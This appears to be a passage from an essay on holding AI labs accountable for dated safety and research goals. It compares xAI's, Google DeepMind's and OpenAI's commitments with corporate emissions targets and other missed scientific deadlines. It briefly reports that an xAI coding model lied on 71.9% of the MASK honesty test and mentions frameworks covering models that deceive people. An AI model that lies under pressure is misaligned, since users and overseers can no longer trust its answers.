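The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, was already tracking xAI when the company issued the draft. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks, and on 19 February 2025 the Midas Project listed xAI among those that had fallen short. The three-month date then passed without an update. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that by 17 July xAI had also released Grok 4 without a system card.

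xAI published the updated framework on 20 August, 102 days after the original due date. Its opening pages don't explain the delay. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised it within two weeks, and the blog later noted that xAI hadn't replied. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls the same document six months late, because it counts from the February 2025 deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. Both counts are right, but they measure different promises.

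The update still leaves many thresholds unset. The draft had given "<50%" as an example limit on how often a model may lie on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with the ones it gives under pressure to lie. The August version adopts the same figure, written as "less than 1 out of 2". It also adds a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But xAI has dropped the thresholds the draft suggested for tests of virology and hacking skills, though it still lists the tests. It says it plans to add more thresholds but gives no date.

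A week later, xAI released a coding model that was dishonest on 71.9% of the MASK test, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. That result broke one of the few numerical limits in the framework xAI had eventually delivered. The company argued that the result didn't raise serious concerns because people would use the model mainly for coding, but the framework makes no exception for models used that way.

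xAI has continued to revise the framework. xAI says that the December 2025 version complies with California's law on transparency in frontier AI, and xAI (2026) gives 30 June 2026 as the effective date of a later one. The goal of February 2025 never lapsed, because xAI did publish the update. It missed the date and then delivered late, and the record should keep both facts.

### Google DeepMind's aim of full implementation

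In May 2024, Google DeepMind introduced a framework for detecting dangerous capabilities in its models and responding to them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company aimed to have it "fully implemented by early 2025". In the framework itself, Google DeepMind left out "fully" and added that it expected to implement the framework well before the risks appeared. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company planned to *start* implementing its auditing tools by 2025. A company that ran its first test in December 2024 would have met the target Albergotti reported, even though it might have been far from full implementation.

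Judging by the framework, full implementation would require Google DeepMind to define the capability levels that would make a model dangerous, test its models often enough to get advance warning that one was approaching such a level, and apply a plan to reduce the danger. Albergotti describes a schedule of retesting whenever the computing power used in training grew sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning. Outsiders would need records of those tests, and of what the company did when a model triggered a warning, to know whether it had met these requirements.

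DeepMind's framework left the company plenty of room to decide what to do after a warning. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework doesn't connect safeguards to particular test results, and that it often uses "aim" but never "commit". If a framework only requires the company to make a plan when the time comes, the company can fully implement it without anyone knowing how it would treat a dangerous model.

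On 4 February 2025, at about the time the goal fell due, Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that it covered models that might learn to deceive people. The new version is evidence that staff were still working on the framework, but not that they had implemented the first version. It also makes the original goal harder to grade, because "this initial framework" was by then out of date.

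On 9 April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. This gap was more visible because reporters could spot it without access to Google's records. Google DeepMind may still have run the tests, but without the report, outsiders lacked an obvious way to check.

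Google DeepMind (2025) published a third version of the framework that September, describing how it assesses risks and applies safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level. It added another set of capability levels in April 2026. The company seems to have put much of the framework into practice, though this doesn't establish that it had done so by early 2025. Model Republic describes a later lapse, in which users appear to have had access to an unannounced Gemini model for seven days while Google pointed to safety tests of its predecessor. Google said it had run additional tests that confirmed the model was safe to launch. Even a week's gap matters if every new model has to go through the process before release.

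### Telling a lapsed goal from one pursued elsewhere

Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's Superalignment target both became harder to track after they were announced. Google DeepMind kept revising its framework under the same name, and described its current practice in more detail each time. But the people who had put their names to OpenAI's goal left the company, and the work no longer had a separate team.

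A reorganisation is weak evidence by itself that a lab has dropped a goal. Companies often close teams, and moving researchers closer to the people who build the models might even help them. Later plans are better evidence, because a lab that still means to meet a date has to schedule its other work to fit. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher is therefore a stronger sign that the Superalignment target lapsed than the end of the team was.

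A lab may also have dropped a research goal if it starts to mention only the general subject, because a lab still pursuing a specific result usually has reason to name it, if only to recruit people. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. That description could cover a serious attempt to align superintelligence, but also many other kinds of work.

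Recent results count for more than either, if they bear on the original standard. For Superalignment, OpenAI would need to publish evidence about controlling systems that people can't supervise, in enough detail for outside experts to challenge it. A paper on making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests could be valuable without being evidence of progress toward that goal.

Sometimes the quickest way to find out whether a lab has dropped a goal is to ask. A lab that is quietly pursuing the goal can name the person in charge and say what it expects to have by the date. Security might prevent it from describing its methods, but rarely from confirming the goal. Avoiding a direct question is much better evidence of a lapse than silence when nobody has asked. The senators' twelve questions to OpenAI did not include this one, which could have settled a great deal.

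### Recording a miss before the date

A goal can lapse years before anyone is entitled to call it missed. The lab owes a serious attempt from the day it announces the goal, but it owes the result only by the date. It helps to record the effort and the result separately:

| Goal | Due | Entry on 4 December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Effort: probably lapsed. Result: not yet due | A restated date with a plan, or a solution that convinces outside experts |
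| OpenAI: 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | Insiders say the team received far less; the total for the whole company is unknown | Published figures for work on superintelligence alignment alone |
| xAI: updated risk framework | 10 May 2025 | Missed, then delivered 102 days late | Nothing, since the date has passed |
| Google DeepMind: initial framework fully implemented | Early 2025 | Work continued; implementation by the date not demonstrated | Records of the tests and responses from that period |

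If nobody had complained about Superalignment until July 2027, OpenAI could have taken credit for an ambitious safety goal for three years after it disbanded the team. Researchers choosing where to work, and governments deciding whether to fund alignment research themselves, need to know sooner whether a lab is still pursuing its goal. But a grader who marks the goal "missed" too early may be wrong, and gives the lab less reason to revive the work.

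It's fair to record a miss early if the lab admits that it won't make the date, or if a necessary step can no longer fit into the time left. OpenAI's footnote implies such a step, because outside experts would need time to test a proposed solution before it could convince them. Six months would be quick for a problem this hard, so OpenAI would have to publish a solution by about 5 January 2027 for the community to accept it by 5 July. If it hasn't, a grader can reasonably mark the goal as missed and promise to reverse the grade if OpenAI still meets the deadline, since AI systems may speed up alignment research enough to make that possible.

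The grader should wait longer to judge the computing pledge, because OpenAI could still deliver the whole amount in the final months, and by now it could probably do so quite cheaply. The grader should count only computing power spent on superintelligence alignment, since that is what OpenAI promised in 2023.

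## Checking whether a missed or moved date has consequences

Recording a goal as missed changes nothing at a lab unless somebody acts on it. Karnofsky expects much of the pressure to come from embarrassment, but a missed goal can't embarrass anyone until people know about it. Few of the AI labs' research goals have fallen due, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when a lab misses one. There is better data on companies' targets to cut carbon emissions. Two other research goals, a simulated human brain and the first trials of AI-designed drugs, suggest when missing or moving a date has consequences.

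### Who could hold a lab to a date

For a public date to make a lab answerable, someone has to notice that the date has passed or changed, be able to tell a miss from a success, and be able to withhold something the lab wants, such as their labour, money, good publicity or legal permission. But the people who know most about a lab's progress are seldom free to punish the lab.

Staff meet the first two conditions better than anyone. They know whether a project has people and computing power, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Leike used that leverage when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised it publicly. In 2026 Drake Thomas admitted that staff had oversold Anthropic's old policy, which added to the public record but did not deprive the company of anything. Employees' salaries and shares also depend on the lab's success, and most of those working on a capability goal presumably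 want it to succeed.

A board can demand the internal evidence, and it can cut an executive's pay or replace them. Anthropic's board receives the unredacted Roadmap and had to approve the July 2026 change to the company's policy. It can therefore question a missed goal, but approving new rules is different from penalising a failure under the old ones. Boards also rarely announce that they cut a bonus over a late research result, so outsiders could easily miss such a penalty.

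Journalists are good at noticing when a lab redescribes a goal or judges its own success. The Decoder spotted OpenAI's new description of its automated researcher in June 2026. The day after OpenAI declared its research intern finished, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) put in the headline that the company had graded its own work. Without access to the lab's records, though, a reporter can question such a grade but can't replace it with a better one.

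Watchdog groups are in a similar position, though they keep better records. The Midas Project was already tracking xAI before its promised update came late, but it had no funding or permission it could withhold from the company. An outside evaluator such as METR has a little more power, because a lab that wants an independent review needs the reviewer to put its name on the result. METR's statement that Anthropic had removed most of the most useful evidence made that review less valuable to Anthropic.

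Governments can withhold much more, but they can ask the wrong question, as senators did when they wrote to OpenAI in 2024. California's transparency law gives the state more leverage, and xAI says it revised its framework in December 2025 to comply. But requiring a company to publish its plans doesn't oblige it to achieve a research result.

Investors can ask to see private data before funding the next stage of the work, and they can refuse to fund it. But they may not care about a missed date, as Isomorphic Labs found in 2026.

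### How forecasters defined success

Forecasting sites seem well suited to dated goals because someone has to write down in advance what will count as success. FutureSearch (2026) publishes probabilities for milestones in automating AI research. In October, it gave a 43% probability that OpenAI's September announcement satisfied one of them. It was unsure because the milestone called for an "autonomous" system, and it was unclear whether OpenAI had claimed to have one.

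OpenAI promised an "automated" intern, though, not an "autonomous" one. *Autonomous AI-Led Training Runs at Frontier Labs by 2028* (2026), another forecasting question, also replaces "automated" with "autonomous" when it describes OpenAI's target. If FutureSearch resolves its question as "no", OpenAI will have missed FutureSearch's milestone, but not necessarily its own goal.

*Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* and *AI for AI 1* are questions on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. Both are related to labs' stated goals, but neither tests one. They differ a great deal in how much they leave to judgement.

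| Question | What counts as success | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's intern milestone | A lab has an "autonomous" system that can take on research problems | A reading of what the lab announced |
| *Autonomous AI-Led Training Runs* | An AI agent starts and manages a training run worth over $10 million by itself | An official statement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous* | For the top 20 AI papers of December 2026, whether an agent did the research after receiving one high-level goal | Three judges chosen in advance |
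| *AI for AI 1* | "there is a model that I can use instead of hiring an intern" | The author's judgement, "somewhat subjectively" |

The panel of judges is the best of these for a research goal. The author has bet $1,000 on the outcome and has given up the right to decide it. Relying on an official statement is simple, but it again lets a lab grade itself through what it chooses to publish.

Bettors seem to prefer events that require less judgement. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Orrery, a site that tracks such markets, lists one on whether the public would be able to use GPT-6 by a date in September 2026. Anyone can check whether a product is on sale, but someone still has to decide the odd cases. The betting site Kalshi leaves these to a staff member with good judgement, according to Astral Codex Ten's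 *Mantic Monday*.

A lab loses no money in a prediction market on its goal, whichever side wins the bet. Such a market is mainly useful as an early warning. If the price of "OpenAI has an automated researcher by March 2028" fell sharply one week, reporters would have a reason to ask why, particularly since some of the bettors might work at OpenAI. Drew writes that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

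### What happened to emissions targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting emissions by 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which regularly surveys companies for climate data. The researchers included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. They counted a target as achieved if the company reported that it was, as failed if the company's final report showed that it fell short, and as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before the end.

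| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 (61%) | 88 (8%) | 320 (31%) |
| Issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Received media coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Targets therefore disappeared nearly four times as often as they failed. Some companies dropped a target because they had set a more ambitious one. Finnair did something similar, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 arrived, its financial statements didn't mention its target for that year, and it had new targets for 2025 and 2045.

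Where a company had promised to cut its total emissions by a fixed percentage, the researchers could work out the result from its published emissions. They found that 63% of the disappeared targets of this kind would have been missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 would have missed them. Adding the 88 acknowledged failures gives 290, or 28% of the sample, more than three times the reported failure rate.

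Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had acknowledged them. It also covered only 48 of the 633 successes, so the study shows general neglect of outcomes more clearly than leniency towards failure.

The researchers found no significant investor reaction in share prices or trading over the few days around the release of the results. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them also saw no significant fall in media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. One rating agency, MSCI, did give lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. The study included only 88 failures, so it could have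 overlooked small effects, but it found little sign of a large one.

When the companies announced their targets, media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved, though share prices again didn't move significantly. The press covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' outcomes. NewClimate Institute concludes that the system "rewards ambition over action".

The exceptions suggest that publicity might bring consequences. Headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed their targets, and over the following ten days or so their shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected. Both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. These are only two companies, and other news could have moved their shares. But both had been open about failing, and the companies that went quiet did not face the same consequences. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public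 may be punishing companies for honesty.

### What companies did about their White House commitments

To penalise an AI company for missing a goal, people must first be able to judge whether the company met it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well outsiders can do this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. The researchers divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had satisfied.

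The average was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores measure published evidence, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have done nothing, or it may not have published what it did. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof.

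Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, which is partly understandable, because explaining your defences can help attackers. The average is 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average can't exceed 21% if only five companies scored above zero and none scored more than two-thirds.

Some high scores are not very informative either. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta earned its point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them.

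Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. A phrase such as "empowering trust and safety teams" is hard to score, even for a grader who has found all the documents.

The study doesn't show what the commitments changed. Companies may have done the same things without them. For example, all 16 satisfied the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but such reports are also good advertising. The study also had no penalty to examine, because the White House didn't set up a system for monitoring the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making this kind of commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done.

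### What carries over to research goals

The emissions study is a better guide to safety goals than to capability goals. Cutting emissions costs money and often brings in little, so a company has a reason to quietly drop the target. The same is true of much safety work. OpenAI is unlikely to quietly drop its goal of building an automated researcher, because it wants one for commercial reasons and would be keen to announce it.

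Research goals are probably harder to grade than emissions targets, because a phrase like "most model problems" has no unit, starting year or repeated survey to track it. Even with all three, almost a third of the companies stopped reporting on their emissions targets. Missing a research goal is also less blameworthy on average, because a company has more control over its emissions than over whether it makes a discovery.

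AI labs get far more attention than most of the companies in the study. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose emissions received more media coverage were more likely to achieve their targets and less likely to let them disappear. Coverage may have pushed companies to meet their targets, or companies that were already doing well may have attracted more coverage. Either way, the few leading labs can't count on the obscurity that protected hundreds of manufacturers, though they can still benefit from goals too vague for a reporter to judge whether they were met.

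### Henry Markram's ten years

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that a supercomputer could simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* describes how he won over the European Commission with this vision. In January 2013, the EU chose his Human Brain Project for about €1 billion in funding over ten years.

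Neuroscientists rebelled in 2014, five years before Markram's date. The immediate cause was a new plan that removed a whole branch of neuroscience and 18 laboratories from the project. In the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), they complained of narrow science and poor management, and warned of a significant risk that the project would fail to meet its goals. They pledged not to apply for its partnering projects, worth about €50 million a year, and asked the Commission to spend the money elsewhere if its review didn't fix the problems. More than 800 scientists eventually signed.

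The critics met all three conditions: they noticed the change of plan, they had the expertise to judge whether the science was credible, and the project needed their cooperation. The Commission had the money but had judged the original promise poorly. The secret jury of 25 that chose the project included at least one neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields.

A mediation committee of 27 scientists then sided with the critics on almost every point, with two members dissenting. It said the project had raised "unrealistic expectations". Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the reviewers wanted the simulation broken into smaller pieces. The project dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram had led and gave its powers to a board of 22. Every research group, including Markram's, had to reapply for money every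 two years.

The simulation was harder to change. Peter Dayan, who sat on the mediation committee, said in Science|Business's *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* that the project had adopted much of the advice on governance but rather little of the advice on science. Another critic couldn't tell from the new agreement whether anyone would rethink the simulation.

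The consequence of missing the ten-year deadline was a critical article, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), which appeared on the anniversary of the talk and reported that Markram hadn't succeeded. By then he had been out of the project's leadership for years. The project continued until 2023 and never simulated a whole brain, although it produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and tools that researchers still use. It received €607 million in all, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. That was well short of €1 billion, but the gap shouldn't all be treated as a penalty, because some governments had been slow to commit their share from the beginning.

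The same article quotes Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, who doubts that it would have got its money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached". If he is right, the promise had already helped win the funding by 2013, and a bad review in 2019 could do little to discourage the next person from making a similar promise.

### Isomorphic Labs' first clinical trials

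Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Alphabet spun out of Google DeepMind, has been much less exposed to its critics. On 21 January 2025, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos that the company would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, adding, "That's the plan" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). He hedged with "hopefully," but the result and the date were clear.

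He was back at Davos a year later, and now expected the first trials by the end of 2026. The miss was fairly easy to recognise, and Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported the delay the same day.

In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Hassabis had told Bloomberg he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before a drug is tested in people. The company had since begun those trials. Although people do mix up such terms, the explanation became public about sixteen months after the remark, and only after Reuters had reported a delay. It also changed the goal from one the company had missed to one it might have met. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) had quoted the company on designing its own drugs and putting them "into human clinical trials".

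By November, there was no firm date. NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* reported that Hassabis declined to update the target for his first cancer drug and said there would be more to announce in 2027. The company described that programme as close to preclinical studies, yet in the same week Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology. Both could be true, because companies use "preclinical" for both early laboratory work and the formal safety studies that precede a human trial. The two meanings also make it hard to check Hassabis's account of what he had meant.

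As of 4 December 2026, the second date hasn't passed. Isomorphic could still start a trial of another drug this month, but it no longer seems to be telling people to expect one.

Investors gave Isomorphic $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November, at a reported valuation of around $50 billion. The delay didn't stop them from investing, though they might have paid even more if a trial had begun on time. A partner at Sequoia, which helped lead the November round, said he was confident because Isomorphic's models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Hassabis described the aim as a platform for designing hundreds of drugs a year rather than "any specific program or specific drug". If investors are buying the platform, a year's delay to one drug matters little to them. They may also have seen private results that justify their patience.

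Some of the press was less patient. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* pointed out that the company was worth more than several established drugmakers and had yet to test a medicine in humans. The column had no power to withhold $5 billion, though, and its argument was about biology and the share price.

Markram depended on public money and on colleagues who disagreed with him, whereas Isomorphic depends mainly on people who already think it will probably succeed eventually. The leading AI labs raise money in much the same way as Isomorphic, which is a reason to expect investors to do little when a lab moves a research date.

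### Whether to penalise a miss

Penalizing missed goals more heavily could lead labs to announce only the goals they are likely to meet. Suppose a lab gains 2 points of goodwill by announcing a goal and loses 5 if it misses. A goal with a 30% chance of success then has an expected value of 2 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.5, so a sensible lab keeps it private. A goal with a 95% chance has an expected value of 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.75, so the lab announces it. The public would see a record of success but learn nothing about the difficult work.

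The emissions study gives some support to this worry. In countries with carbon pricing or compulsory environmental disclosure, companies achieved fewer of their targets, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. These countries differ from the others in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Companies certainly keep making promises when failure has few consequences. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, though nobody knows how many would do so if missing one had serious consequences.

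A better rule is to penalise silence more than an honest report of a miss. In the same example, if the lab loses 1 point for reporting a miss and 3 for saying nothing, it will report its misses. Announcing the difficult goal is then worth 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 points, so the lab has reason to announce that too. At present, companies are often penalised more for admitting a miss than for staying silent. The three companies that the press covered for missing their emissions targets had all admitted missing them.

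Jiang and colleagues propose fixed dates for announcing climate results, as companies already have for their earnings. AI labs could do the same. If reporters know which day a lab will publish its result, they can prepare questions, and a missing announcement is itself news. Anthropic's policy already does part of this by requiring its Risk Reports to cover missed goals, though the report can come months after the date.

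The rule needs some protection against evasion. A lab could comply by issuing a vague statement, so its report should quote the original goal in full and cover what happened to each part. A lab could also announce an ambitious goal, make no effort, and report failure, so it should have to disclose what it tried and roughly what resources it used. Neither requirement would stop a lab from announcing no goals. If the public needs to know about a project, as OpenAI says it does about self-improving AI, a law would have to require disclosure.

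Failure should also not be tolerated when the lab controlled the result, as xAI did with its updated framework and OpenAI did with its pledge of computing power.

Hassabis's date falls on the other side of that line, because nobody can make a drug candidate safe enough for people just by ordering it done. In January, someone should ask Isomorphic whether anyone had taken one of its drugs in a clinical trial by the end of 2026. If Hassabis says no and explains why, he should lose very little. If he declines to discuss the date again, reporters should put that in the headline, and investors should ask how far they can rely on the next date.
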